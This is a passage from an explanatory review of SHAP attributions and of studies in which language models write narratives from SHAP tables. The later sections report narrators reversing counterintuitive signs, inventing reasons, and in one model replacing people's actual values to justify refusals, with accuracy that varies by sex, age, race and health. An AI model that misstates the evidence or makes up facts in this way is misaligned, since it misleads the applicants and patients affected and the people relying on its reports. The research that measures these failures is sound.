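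In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this kind of example. Their theorem covers SHAP and every other method with two properties. The attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline, and in a model that sums a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution must depend only on its own function. Suppose someone uses a feature's attribution to predict whether raising the feature slightly would raise or lower the output. If the class of possible models is rich enough, no rule for making that prediction is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

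The proof works by changing the model far away from the person. This changes the average output, and therefore the SHAP value, but not the model's behaviour near the person. A model can therefore combine any local behaviour with any SHAP value. For example, two models can both give a feature a SHAP value of +3 at that point, even though increasing the feature slightly raises one model's output and lowers the other's.

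This result is about the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also prove one about averages. They take models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explain the prediction at x = 1. With a baseline centred on 0 and an average of xⁿ between 0.5 and 1, SHAP and the slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of the models. For instance, if a = 1, n = 2 and the average of x² is 0.75, the output at x = 1 is 0 and the average output is 0.75, so the SHAP value is −0.75 even though the slope is +1.

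They then tested neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each feature, they raised and lowered the value by up to a tenth of its range, recorded which direction gave the higher output, and checked whether SHAP had predicted it. In almost all the experiments, SHAP's accuracy was close to that of random guessing. On the tabular datasets, the gradient and LIME sometimes did much better.

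The baseline probably explains part of this poor result. The test took a high SHAP value as evidence that raising the feature would raise the output. In the hiring model, that rule would fail for everyone with less than 8 years of experience, because their SHAP values for experience are negative even though each extra year adds 2 points. Dividing the SHAP value by the distance from the average would recover the weight, and Bilodeau and colleagues accept that linear models are an exception to their theorem. The results for Integrated Gradients, a related method in their experiments, also suggest that the baseline matters. It generally did better when its reference case set every feature to the minimum rather than the average. Nobody can be below the minimum, so that reference case avoids the confusion. This objection does not affect the theorem, which applies to any way of reading the value.

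*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which contrasts its results with this theorem, proves that attribution to single features fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attribution to groups of features can succeed. A narrative could apply this by describing the joint effect of absences and club attendance, but the reason it gave would be less specific.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct method of running the model again with different values. They estimate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases where any of 10 continuous features affects a suitably smooth model. Their theorem doesn't cover the entry for the student without family support, since it requires features with more than a few possible values, but interactions can still make the entry's SHAP sign misleading. The school could check with a single extra run by changing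 "no" to "yes", leaving everything else as it was, and seeing whether the forest's prediction rose or fell.

### The same sign for similar people?

A narrator may also generalise from one person's SHAP values to other people. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) show how this can go wrong in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, using a model that predicts heart disease. They compared one patient with the 50 patients most similar in all features. Even among those of the same or nearly the same age, the SHAP value for age was positive for some and negative for others.

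In another example, the signs followed a tidy but misleading pattern. Across the patient's neighbours, the SHAP value for age rose with age, as a doctor would expect. But when Günther and colleagues changed only the patient's age in the model, the predicted risk fell as age went up. This can happen because a change in age can also change the SHAP values of other features, say, chest pain during exercise, and a plot of the values for age doesn't show that.

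This cannot happen in an additive model, which sums one term per feature, because the marginal SHAP values for age follow the age term exactly. Most models are not additive everywhere, but some are close to additive among similar people. Günther and colleagues therefore propose an explanation card that shows the SHAP values of similar patients and how the prediction changes when one feature varies. If the two don't match, the card warns the doctor against reading the SHAP pattern as the model's response. A narrator given such a card could support statements about similar patients, which it could not do with an ordinary SHAP table.

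### Would the sign come out the same again?

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) traces differences between repeated explanations to three sources of randomness: the orderings or sets of features the software samples, the cases it uses to fill in missing values, and the training of the model.

SHAP software that averages a random sample of orderings can give a feature the wrong sign. For the applicant with the large loan, half the orderings give the loan −4 and half give +2, so the exact value is −1. An estimate from 10 random orderings would be positive about 17% of the time, and one from 100 orderings less than once in a thousand times. Nobody would need to sample with two features, but with 25 some software has to. The version of SHAP for tree models, which He and Martens used, works through the trees directly instead of sampling, so sampled orderings can't explain the family-support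 sign.

Training affects the signs of SHAP values most when features overlap. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are almost identical, both average 0, and a person has a value of 1 for each. One training run produces the model 3x₁ − x₂ and another produces x₁ + x₂. Both predict 2, but marginal SHAP gives x₂ a value of −1 in the first model and +1 in the second. Conditional SHAP gives it about +1 in both. The marginal values describe each model correctly, but the difference between the models is an accident of training, with no deeper reason for a reader to find.

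*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are strongly related, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In one experiment, 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds disagreed about the order of 23% of the feature pairs. The least stable pair had a flip rate of 0.51, about the same as a coin toss. When the train-test split also varied, the share of unstable pairs rose to 37%.

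These figures are about rank, and two features can easily swap ranks without either changing sign. *RoSHAP* (2026) notes that existing approaches have mainly examined average size, the stability of rankings and the uncertainty of predictions. Much less is known about how often signs flip. Values close to zero should flip most easily, so it makes sense to give a narrator only the values furthest from zero. But this doesn't prevent every flip. In the example with two overlapping features, x₂ changed from −1 to +1 even though it wasn't small in either model.

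Even the way the data are laid out can change a sign. Kumar and colleagues point out that adding a copy of a feature changes the conditional SHAP values, although the predictions stay the same. In the loan example, suppose the table lists the high income in several identical columns. Knowing any one of them reveals the income, so the loan now comes before the income in fewer of the orderings:

| Columns for income | Share of orderings with the loan first | SHAP value of the loan |
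|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | +0.5 |

Columns are rarely exact copies in practice, but gross income, net income and salary would come close. Whoever prepares the data decides whether to keep all three, usually without thinking about explanations.

### What a SHAP sign supports

The student without family support had a positive SHAP value for that entry. Sentences that sound much alike need different amounts of further evidence:

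| Sentence in a narrative | What it needs besides the positive sign |
|---|---|
| "SHAP gives the lack of family support a positive share of the difference between your prediction and the average." | The right baseline and output scale |
| "With family support, your predicted chance of passing would have been lower." | Another run of the forest with that entry changed |
| "The lack of support also raises the prediction for similar students." | SHAP values or further runs for those students |
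| "Any model trained on these records would treat you this way." | Several retrained models |
| "Family support makes students less likely to pass." | Evidence about students, which no SHAP table contains |

The usual wording, "the lack of family support raised your predicted chance", is a fair short version of the first sentence, but most readers will probably also take it to mean the second. With marginal SHAP and a yes-or-no feature, the second follows from the first in an additive model, but it may not in a forest.

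DeepSeek's claim that the lack of family support counted against the student contradicts the SHAP table. Adding that support might still have raised the forest's prediction, just as paying off the loan would have lowered the applicant's score. But DeepSeek had no evidence for that either, since it could not run the forest.

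## How often do language models reverse a counterintuitive sign?

DeepSeek's sentence about family support is a single case, but since 2024 researchers have checked thousands of narratives for sign reversals and found rates from under 1% to 100%. The rate depends mostly on which model writes the narrative and how surprising the sign is, and to a lesser extent on whether the narrative has to explain a refusal.

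### Turning the narrative back into numbers

Reading thousands of narratives next to their SHAP tables would take people a long time, so Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues gave the job to a second language model, the extractor. It reads a narrative without seeing the SHAP table and fills in three entries for each feature. The rank is the feature's place in the narrative's order of importance. The sign is the direction in which the feature supposedly pushed the prediction. The value is the person's own value for the feature, if the narrative states it. A short program then compares the entries with the SHAP table and works out an accuracy for each of the three:

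accuracy = Σ δ(xⱼ, xⱼ*) / (n − m)

Here n is the number of features, and m is the number for which the extractor found no entry. The sum runs over the remaining features, where δ is 1 if the extracted entry xⱼ matches the table's entry xⱼ* and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a narrative covers four features, gets three directions right, and states two values, both correctly. Its sign accuracy is 3/4 = 75%. Its value accuracy is 2/(4 − 2) = 100%, because unstated values don't count. If it also swaps the two most important features, its rank accuracy is 2/4 = 50%, because the swap puts two features in the wrong place. He and Martens count unstated entries as correct, which can only raise the result. Sign entries are rarely missing, because the extractor has to choose plus or minus for each feature it finds. If a sentence is too vague to give a direction, the extractor has to guess.

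Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested their extractor, GPT-4o, in two ways. First, they shuffled the SHAP values among the features in 60 tables, had narratives written from the shuffled tables, and compared the narratives with the original tables. The extractor found errors in all 60. Second, they tested it on 60 narratives that members of the research team had written by hand, and it flagged 8. Seven of those contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording, so the extractor wrongly rejected only one of 53 sound narratives.

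The first test is less useful for counting reversals than it looks, because shuffling the SHAP values also changes the ranks, and one wrong rank was enough to fail a narrative. An extractor that always entered the sensible sign, regardless of the text, could still have flagged all 60 narratives.

A later check by Van den Bulck and colleagues is more reassuring. Their extractor was Grok 4.20, whose developer had made none of the models that wrote the narratives. They compared 100 of its extractions with the narratives by hand. Of these, 94 had no errors, and only one of the six errors concerned a sign. At three features per narrative, that is one misread sign in about 300.

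Even so, the choice of extractor affects the score. When He and Martens had five language models read the same 100 narratives, the measured sign accuracy ranged from 94.0% to 96.5%, depending on the model. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, compared GPT-5.4-mini with a rule-based extractor that searches near each feature's name for words such as "raises" and "lowers". Measured agreement with the SHAP signs was generally higher with the language model, especially for narratives written for patients. A gap of two or three points between narrators may therefore mean very little.

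### Tables with every sign inverted

In December 2024, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reported the first evidence that narrators reverse surprising signs. They took 20 predictions from each of three datasets (football matches, German loans and secondary-school students). Four narrators each wrote a narrative for each of the 60 predictions, and the researchers ran the experiment four times.

With ordinary SHAP tables, the narrators got at least 96% of the signs right, and the team members who wrote narratives by hand from the same tables got about 97% right. In a separate comparison, a short prompt with the same data but few instructions lowered sign accuracy to between 76.8% and 92.4%, depending on the narrator. Some of that drop may come from vague wording, because only the longer prompt told the narrator to make each direction clear.

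The researchers then inverted the tables before passing them to the narrators. They kept the sizes of the SHAP values in place but reversed the order of the features, so that the most important became the least important. They also flipped each feature's sign. For example, if the table for the football team with two goals and eight attempts on goal had only those two rows, the inverted version would give the attempts +0.134 and the goals −0.051. A faithful narrative would then have to report that scoring twice had lowered the team's chance of the award.

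The extracted signs were compared with the *original* tables. A narrator that followed its inverted table exactly would score zero, so every sign that matched the original was a reversal of the table the narrator had been given. The ranges below cover the four runs:

| Narrator | Signs reversed, ordinary tables | Signs reversed, inverted tables |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3–1.7% | 28.8–31.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.8% | 30.8–31.2% |
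| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2–1.7% | 23.7–26.7% |
| Mistral Large (2407) | 0.4–1.7% | 15.0–17.5% |

The results for ordinary tables would predict a reversal rate of about 4% at most. Each of the 60 narratives covers four features, so the lowest and highest rates correspond to about 36 and 75 reversed signs out of 240.

The researchers pooled all 320 narratives that the four models had written from inverted student tables and checked which signs the narrators had reversed. The feature "failures", the number of classes a student had previously failed, had the highest reversal rate. This fits the idea that narrators correct implausible claims. It is hard to see why failing more classes would help a student pass, while a busy social life could plausibly help or harm.

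The reversals also went in the intuitive direction, but Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues warn that this is weak evidence. A student with many past failures normally has a negative SHAP value for them, and the inverted table makes it positive. Any reversal by the narrator can only make it negative again, which is also the intuitive sign. A narrator that reversed signs at random would show the same pattern. The better evidence is that reversals became much more frequent once the tables were inverted and were concentrated in "failures".

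These rates are hard to apply to real SHAP tables. Inverting every sign produces some absurd claims that a forest would hardly ever learn, such as goals harming a football team, but also some that sound plausible, which probably lower the average reversal rate. From the paper's description, the inversion also seems to have left the predicted probability unchanged. A student with a high predicted chance of passing would then often have a table in which the main features counted against passing. Restoring the signs made the narrative fit both the prediction and common sense, so the experiment cannot separate their effects on the reversal rate.

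### Explaining a refusal

Van den Bulck and colleagues used unaltered tables, but only for people who had received bad news. Their study of November 2026 covers four datasets, with a random forest for each:

| Dataset | The forest predicts | Decision to explain | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| German loans | Bad credit risk | No credit | 25% |
| Employees in Saudi Arabia | Leaving the company | No promotion | 40% |
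| Students in Portugal | Failing the final year | Remedial classes | 10% |
| Law school applicants | Failing the bar exam | No admission | 50% |

The decisions are hypothetical additions to the data, except for credit. From each dataset, the researchers sampled 100 people whose predicted risk reached the threshold. Five narrators then explained each decision using the three features with the largest SHAP values. None of the forests used protected attributes such as sex, age or race, but the narrators wrote about each person under several conditions, with prompts that disclosed these attributes, withheld them, or changed the value of one.

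With the true attributes disclosed, the narrators had these sign accuracies:

| Narrator | German loans | Saudi employees | Students | Law school | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 99.3% | 97.7% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 98.0% | 91.7% | 95.3% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large (2512) | 81.0% | 92.3% | 88.0% | 97.3% | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 92.8% | 76.2% |
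| GPT-4o-mini | 60.5% | 64.0% | 71.0% | 89.2% | 71.2% |

In 86% of the errors, the narrative presented a feature that had lowered the predicted risk as a reason for the refusal. Claude made this mistake with 3% of the risk-lowering features it was given. The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Ministral 14B, made it with between 51% and 59%, which is about the error rate of random guessing.

Overall sign accuracy can hide reversed signs. If 40% of the features in the tables are favourable, a narrator that describes every feature as a reason for the refusal, whatever its sign, still gets 60% of the signs right. But it misinforms the applicants about everything that counted in their favour.

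The 86% doesn't show how often narrators reverse counterintuitive signs, because a favourable feature isn't necessarily a surprising one. That requires looking at particular features, as Van den Bulck and colleagues did. They found two mechanisms. In some narratives, an expectation about a feature overrode the SHAP table. In others, the narrator distorted the facts to justify the decision.

### When an expectation overrides the table

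In the German data, three entries sound bad but had favourable SHAP values: having no checking account, having no savings or unknown savings, and having a "critical" credit history. These entries account for 43% of the sign errors in that dataset. GPT-4o-mini never described their direction correctly, while Claude and GPT-4.1 were correct 80% to 94% of the time. Even the best narrators reversed these signs more often than their overall accuracy would suggest.

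The labels for the checking account and the credit history almost certainly come from the faulty 1994 table, so many of these errors might disappear with the corrected labels. But a mislabelled entry still tests whether a narrator follows the SHAP values when they conflict with intuition, and nobody has to alter the values to create the conflict.

The clearest single case is in the Saudi data, where having 1 to 5 years of work experience lowered the predicted risk of leaving for every employee in that category. GPT-4o-mini reversed this sign in 37 of 39 narratives, reasoning that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". That belief is reasonable, but it contradicts the forest's learned pattern. Because the 39 narratives pose nearly the same question, they show how consistently GPT-4o-mini applies an expectation once it has one, but they don't give a reversal rate for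 surprising signs in general.

The error affected some groups much more than others, because they more often had 1 to 5 years of experience:

| Employees | With 1–5 years of experience | Sign of the most important feature correct |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53% | 37% |
| Men | 26% | 70% |
| Aged 21–30 | 69% | 34% |
| Aged 31 and over | 16% | 67% |

GPT-4o-mini's lower accuracy for young employees came from their work experience, so hiding their age from the narrator would not have fixed it. When the researchers presented these employees as older and changed nothing else, accuracy for them only went from 34% to 32%. In a matched comparison, accuracy was still 31% for the young employees presented as older, against 68% for employees who really were older.

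Ranks showed a similar pattern, with GPT-4o-mini naming the checking account as the most important feature in German loan decisions regardless of its actual rank. The account was less often the top feature for women, and GPT-4o-mini identified the top feature correctly in 65% of cases for women, compared with 90% for men.

### Refusals with no reason in the table

The second mechanism appeared when nothing in the table supported the decision. For 33% of the sampled students, all three features in the prompt had pushed the prediction towards passing. Ministral and Mistral Large described some of these features as risks. For example, explanations for students who had never failed a class included the phrase "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

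Low thresholds help create such cases. Suppose the forest's average prediction is a 20% chance of failing, and one student gets 12%. The student's SHAP values add up to −8 percentage points, so they explain why this student's predicted risk is below average. The student still has to take remedial classes because the school assigns them at 10% or above. The prompt included the probability and the threshold but not the baseline, and it asked the narrator to explain the decision using the most important features.

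Cutting the table to three rows can have the same effect for a student whose risk is above average. Say the average is 10% and the student's prediction is 13%. The three largest SHAP values could be −2, −1.5 and −1 points, while the other 22 features add 7.5 points in total, about a third of a point each. The student's risk is then above average because of many small contributions, all in rows the narrator never received.

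Van den Bulck and colleagues chose the thresholds to get enough refusals to study, so their rates may overstate the problem in places with higher thresholds. Still, a threshold well below 50% is not unusual when the predicted event is rare or costly. Pratama and Tseng, for example, set theirs at 36.2% for loan defaults. The threshold also cannot fully explain the rates. The small narrators did best on the law school data, where the threshold was 50%, but GPT-4o-mini did worse on the Saudi data at 40% than on the student data at 10%.

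This mechanism also affected students in poor health more. They more often had three favourable features and a bad decision (44%, against 25% of students in good health). With the protected attributes withheld, Ministral got 56% of the signs right for students in poor health and 75% for those in good health. Mistral Large got 83% and 92% right, respectively.

GPT-4o-mini also sometimes changed the facts. Some Saudi employees had received job offers from other companies, but it wrote that they "have had limited external offers" and that this might suggest a lack of confidence in their current role. It had replaced their actual value with the most common value among promoted employees, then based an explanation on it. This happened in 20 of 38 cases when the prompt withheld the protected attributes, but in only 6 of 38 when it disclosed them. Withholding the attributes lowered GPT-4o-mini's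 value accuracy from 95.6% to 84.2% for women and from 94.8% to 81.5% for employees aged 21 to 30. The researchers do not explain why, but the result counts against hiding sex and age as a way to make narratives fair.

In a credit narrative that Pratama and Tseng audited, the language model also seems to have justified the decision. The applicant, who had an income of $92,000, wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture and had a predicted default risk of 94%. Phi-2, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters, wrote that the applicant's age, income and venture plans all raised the risk. According to the attributions, which averaged SHAP and LIME, all three lowered it. The narrative never mentioned the size of the loan, which made by far the largest contribution and was an obvious reason for concern.

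Pratama and Tseng think the model followed its expectations about credit instead of the numbers, including the belief that high income is good. But that belief would have produced the *correct* sign for income. A tendency to make every feature fit the 94% explains the error better. Age is also a doubtful example, because it was not among the four contributions in the prompt, so phi-2 had no sign to reverse. Pratama and Tseng say that one audited narrative cannot establish a failure rate.

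### Accurate narrators and unequal narratives

Across ranks, signs and values, Van den Bulck and colleagues found 19 statistically significant differences in accuracy between groups or conditions. They mostly disadvantaged women and young employees, and none occurred with Claude or GPT-4.1, the two most expensive narrators. At the time of the study, Claude cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini per word of input and 25 times as much per word of output. An institution that picks a cheap model, or a small one it can run on its own computers to protect applicants' privacy, may therefore give less accurate reasons and make more errors for some groups than for others.

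Although the narratives reported signs accurately, they differed by race in other ways. When the prompt disclosed race and sex, 38% of Claude's narratives for non-white law school applicants included a disclaimer that these had played no role, compared with 12% for white applicants. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white lowered the rate to 10%. The disclaimers were true, but they took up part of the 250 words. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the prompt disclosed race and sex, compared with 28.0% when it withheld them.

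GPT-4.1 wrote less positively about boys than about girls in the student data, and presenting girls as boys removed the difference. GPT-4o-mini mentioned health in 27.9% of its narratives for students in poor health and in 1.8% of its narratives for other students. In nearly half of these mentions, it claimed that health affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the forest had not used it. Sign accuracy does not capture this error, because health had no SHAP value.

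### Which models the figures cover

Van den Bulck and colleagues generated their narratives at the end of October 2026, but some of the models they used were much older, including versions of GPT-4o-mini from July 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025. He and Martens measured the first drafts of five other models. The share of correct signs ranged from 92.0% for Llama 3.3 70B to 98.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5 at 98.0%. Musicco and colleagues tested two newer open models, Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 31B, on predictions of diabetes and stroke.

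One of their examples shows that the error persists in at least one newer model. Qwen was explaining to a patient why a forest model had predicted a stroke, and it listed all the top features under a heading that presented them as reasons for the prediction. Two of them, hypertension and gender, had negative SHAP values. The heading alone was enough to reverse both signs, so the narrative may not have contained any false sentence about direction. A second model, acting as reviewer, caught the mistake.

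None of these rates covers the most capable models on sale in December 2026, and high accuracy on ordinary tables is a poor guide to how they would handle surprising ones. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got over 98% of the signs right on ordinary tables but reversed roughly a quarter of them when the tables were inverted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 later did about as well on ordinary tables, in somewhat different tests, but those studies did not repeat the inversion. The nearest substitute for newer models is the handful of German loan entries, on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 were still wrong in 6% to 20% of cases.

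## Why do language models reverse signs or invent reasons for them?

A narrator that reverses a sign has the correct one in its prompt, so missing information can't explain the error. One more promising explanation is that associations learned in training, such as those about family support, sometimes override the SHAP table. Another is that the prompt requires a reason for each effect but the table contains none, so the narrator makes one up or changes the effect to something it can explain. Both could easily contribute to the same error. There is better evidence for the first, but the experiments on narratives have not isolated either.

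Some errors are probably random slips. He and Martens sorted 31 faulty first drafts by apparent cause. They attributed the largest group, which had no visible cause, to the randomness of language models. But a random slip should be about as likely for an expected sign as for a surprising one, so slips can't explain why models reverse surprising signs more often.

### Training against the prompt

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suspect that reversals are a case of knowledge conflict, a clash between what a language model learned in training and what its prompt contains. The idea comes from research on question answering. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre and colleagues, 2021) measured how much models relied on memorised answers when the passage in the prompt contradicted them. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that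 newer models readily accept contradicting evidence if it is coherent and convincing. A SHAP table is weak evidence by that standard because it lists numbers without supporting arguments, which might make models quicker to override it. However, neither study tested SHAP tables.

The explanation only works if language models share people's expectations. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) provide some evidence that they do in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*. They asked 300 people whether single words from product reviews sounded positive or negative, and had BART, an older language model, classify the same words. The two sets of answers correlated strongly. Words in reviews differ from facts about students, but it would be surprising if language models had learned common sense about only one of them.

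The strongest evidence that such expectations cause reversals comes from the experiment with inverted SHAP tables, where reversals became far more common even though the instructions stayed the same. But the inverted tables probably also contradicted the predicted probability, so some of the conflict may have been between two parts of the prompt.

Van den Bulck and colleagues avoided that problem by using unaltered tables, but their narrators might have reversed favourable signs simply to justify bad news. Expectations also seem to matter, since GPT-4o-mini reversed the favourable sign for one to five years of work experience in 95% of cases, compared with at most 59% for favourable features overall.

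However, a narrator can have an expectation without following it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has presumably also learned that a "critical" credit history sounds bad, yet it rarely misdescribed favourable features. Narrators must therefore differ in how much weight they give the prompt when it contradicts what they learned. The cause could be size, training in following instructions, or something else, and we can't tell which from these results.

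Asking the narrator why it reversed a sign would not establish the cause. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) point out in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that a language model can give a reasonable-sounding account of its answer that has little to do with how it produced it. They compared several tests of such accounts on 11 models and five tasks, and got widely differing results. In their view, these tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. GPT-4o-mini's remark that experience goes with stability therefore shows an association it has learned, but doesn't prove that this association caused the reversal.

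A more direct test would keep the SHAP value but rename "family support" to "feature A", so that the narrator would have no expectation about the feature's effect. If expectations cause the reversals, the reversals should then mostly stop. None of these studies included this test.

### Asking for a reason that the table doesn't contain

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues asked the narrator for reasons, in a prompt that He and Martens largely adopted. Van den Bulck and colleagues also asked which features were most important "and why". Reasons are part of what these researchers mean by a narrative, which is supposed to connect causes and effects. They count a text that only restates SHAP values in sentences as a description.

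Readers also want reasons. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for fake-review detection, participants strongly preferred narratives to highlighted words, and one asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant".

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest that asking for reasons can itself lead a narrator to reverse signs when the table is unreasonable enough, because reversing a sign is then easier than finding a reason for it. This is still a conjecture, and their own comparison of two prompts doesn't settle it. The long prompt asked for reasons and produced fewer wrong signs than the short one, but it also told the narrator to make each direction clear, which could easily have outweighed any harm from asking for reasons. The comparison also used ordinary tables, for which sensible reasons are easy to find.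 Testing the conjecture would require giving narrators inverted tables both with and without the request for reasons.

The request explains invented reasons much better than it explains reversals, since the narrator has little except general knowledge to draw on.

### The right sign with the wrong reason

One student in He and Martens had perfect attendance, which slightly lowered the predicted chance of passing. The narrator kept this surprising sign and explained that the model expected some absences, and that perfect attendance "may signal other unmeasured factors". Nothing in the SHAP table supports this explanation, so it is a rationalisation.

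A second language model made the problem worse when it edited the narrative for flow. It dropped the word "may" and wrote that the model "associates zero absences with other unmeasured risk factors", which turned a guess about the student into a claim about the random forest. That claim must be wrong, because a forest can't associate absences with something nobody measured.

Both versions would get full marks for sign accuracy because they give the right direction. He and Martens's extractor records a one-sentence summary of each reason, but their scores use only ranks, signs and values. Scoring the reasons would require information beyond the SHAP table, which has nothing to compare them with.

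How often a student goes out is a good example, because it could plausibly help or harm. For a student who goes out a lot, a narrator could write either of these:

| SHAP value | A reason that would sound right |
|---|---|
| Negative | Evenings out leave less time for homework |
| Positive | An active social life keeps students motivated |

If a programming error flipped the sign of a SHAP value, the narrator could give a reason for the wrong sign, and the narrative would read just as well. A convincing reason is therefore not evidence that the sign is correct.

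The true reason for a surprising sign may be one that few people would guess. In Amazon reviews of car products, Qu and colleagues found that the word "fit" predicts a *negative* review. They say this is because buyers mostly mention fit when a part doesn't fit. Someone who knew only the sign might instead suppose that buyers dislike a tight fit. Qu and colleagues could look at the reviews, and showing people example reviews or common phrases helped them explain such words. A narrator with only a SHAP table has no such examples or phrases to consult.

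Language models also invent reasons when the sign of a SHAP value is unsurprising. In one football narrative, a team's high possession had only slightly improved its chances, "as possession alone doesn't guarantee impactful play". The language model invented this reason to explain the *size* of the SHAP value. The reason makes sense as a comment on football, but the value could also be small because possession overlaps with other features, such as attempts on goal.

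Narrators sometimes find support in the prompt, as Claude did when it mentioned how many approved borrowers also had a "critical" credit history. That figure doesn't explain why such borrowers repay their loans, but someone could check it.

### Scoring reasons by perplexity

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to detect bad reasons automatically by measuring their perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words), the formula is:

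PPL = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Each p is the probability that the language model assigns to a token given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Less likely tokens raise the perplexity. When computed with Llama 3 8B, the perplexity of "Exercise is unhealthy" is almost three times that of "Exercise is healthy".

They first tested the method on single sentences. They took 50 reasons from various narratives, dropped three that only stated facts from the data, and rewrote the other 47 by hand to sound less reasonable. Perplexity rose for 42 of them and fell slightly for five. The largest fall was for a sentence about students' social lives, and they remark that one could argue either way about it.

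The method stopped working when the narrators wrote the unreasonable claims themselves. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues extracted the reasons from narratives based on inverted tables and expected their perplexity to be higher than with ordinary tables. These are the ranges over four runs, as measured by Llama 3 8B:

| Narrator | Perplexity, ordinary tables | Change with inverted tables |
|---|---|---|
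| GPT-4o | 95 to 103 | −7 to +13 |
| Llama 3 70B | 85 to 93 | −18 to −12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 to 88 | −1 to +14 |
| Mistral Large (2407) | 74 to 85 | −16 to −4 |

In every run, two of the narrators gave reasons for inverted signs that were *less* unexpected than the ordinary ones. The pattern held with a second scoring model. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues think this is because narrators generate reasons that make the odd claim sound plausible, rather than simply negating a sensible reason, as the researchers had done by hand. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens tried the method again in a pilot experiment, but dropped it after finding only negligible differences that they couldn't interpret.

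The formula also averages over all tokens, so one surprising token has less effect in a longer sentence. Suppose every token has a probability of 1/10, except for one surprising token with a probability of 1/1,000. In a sentence of four tokens, the surprising one raises the perplexity from 10 to about 32. In a sentence of 20 tokens, the perplexity rises only to about 13. Differences in style and length can easily hide an effect that small.

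Even a perfect measure of plausibility would be a poor guide to faithfulness. If a SHAP table shows exercise lowering the predicted chance of good health, a narrator that keeps the sign and tries to justify it will write something odd and get a bad score. It could get a good score by reversing the sign and writing that exercise is healthy. Choosing narratives by their perplexity would therefore favour reversals.

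### People do similar things

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues didn't give their human writers any inverted tables, so their experiment can't show whether people would also have restored the signs. Research on how people read explanations suggests they might have.

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews. The words had random shades of red, which supposedly indicated how much each word had mattered to an AI system that judged whether a review was positive or negative. For each sentence, the participants rated one word's importance to the system from 1 to 7, which gave 7,500 ratings.

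The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But participants also rated strongly positive or negative words higher than the shade alone would explain. Schuff and colleagues think participants were partly answering the easier question of which words would have mattered to the participants themselves. The effect of positive and negative words is not very secure, because it did not recur in a later experiment with importance scores from a real model. Word length, which has nothing to do with importance, affected the ratings in all three of their experiments. In a follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues found that the marking of neighbouring words also changes how important a word seems.

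Some participants' comments resemble narrators' errors. One participant couldn't see why a full stop would matter and gave it only a 3, even though it was red. This is a little like a sign reversal, because the participant followed their own expectation instead of the display. Another was puzzled by the importance of the word "it" and concluded that the AI must be judging the word by itself. The word's colour was random, so this explanation was a rationalisation.

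Qu and colleagues cite this study as showing that people made up incorrect explanations for the highlighted words. The comments include examples of this, but the ratings measured only how important each word seemed, so they can't show how often it happened.

Experts have trouble as well. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and another explanation tool, and surveyed 197. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. It would therefore be risky to rely on a data scientist's quick look to catch a rationalisation. This doesn't prove that people and language models go wrong for the same reason, although the models did learn from text that people wrote.

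### What "because" adds

Narratives often introduce a reason with the word "because", which can change the subject without the reader noticing. Compare these two sentences:

- "The model gave you a lower chance of passing because you go out often."
- "Going out often lowered your chance of passing because it left you less time for homework."

The first claim is about the random forest, and running the forest again could test it. The second is about the student's life and might be true, but neither the SHAP table nor the forest can confirm it.

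The extractor in Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues has to restate each reason as a separate sentence, which makes this change of subject visible. From the narrative about the team that scored two goals, it extracted the claim that scoring goals is "a key factor in determining a team's performance". This claim is about football and doesn't mention the predictive model.

Even a narrative with perfect scores can mix the two subjects. For the borrower with the "critical" credit history, Claude got every rank, sign and value right, but also wrote that a low checking account balance "signals limited financial cushion" and had "raised concerns" about repayment. A loan officer might reason like that, but a random forest does not. The table shows only that the low balance pushed the predicted risk up.

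More careful wording would help, but readers may still confuse claims about the model with claims about what it is judging. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, participants took explanations to be about both the AI's reasoning and the review itself, and often didn't distinguish between the two.

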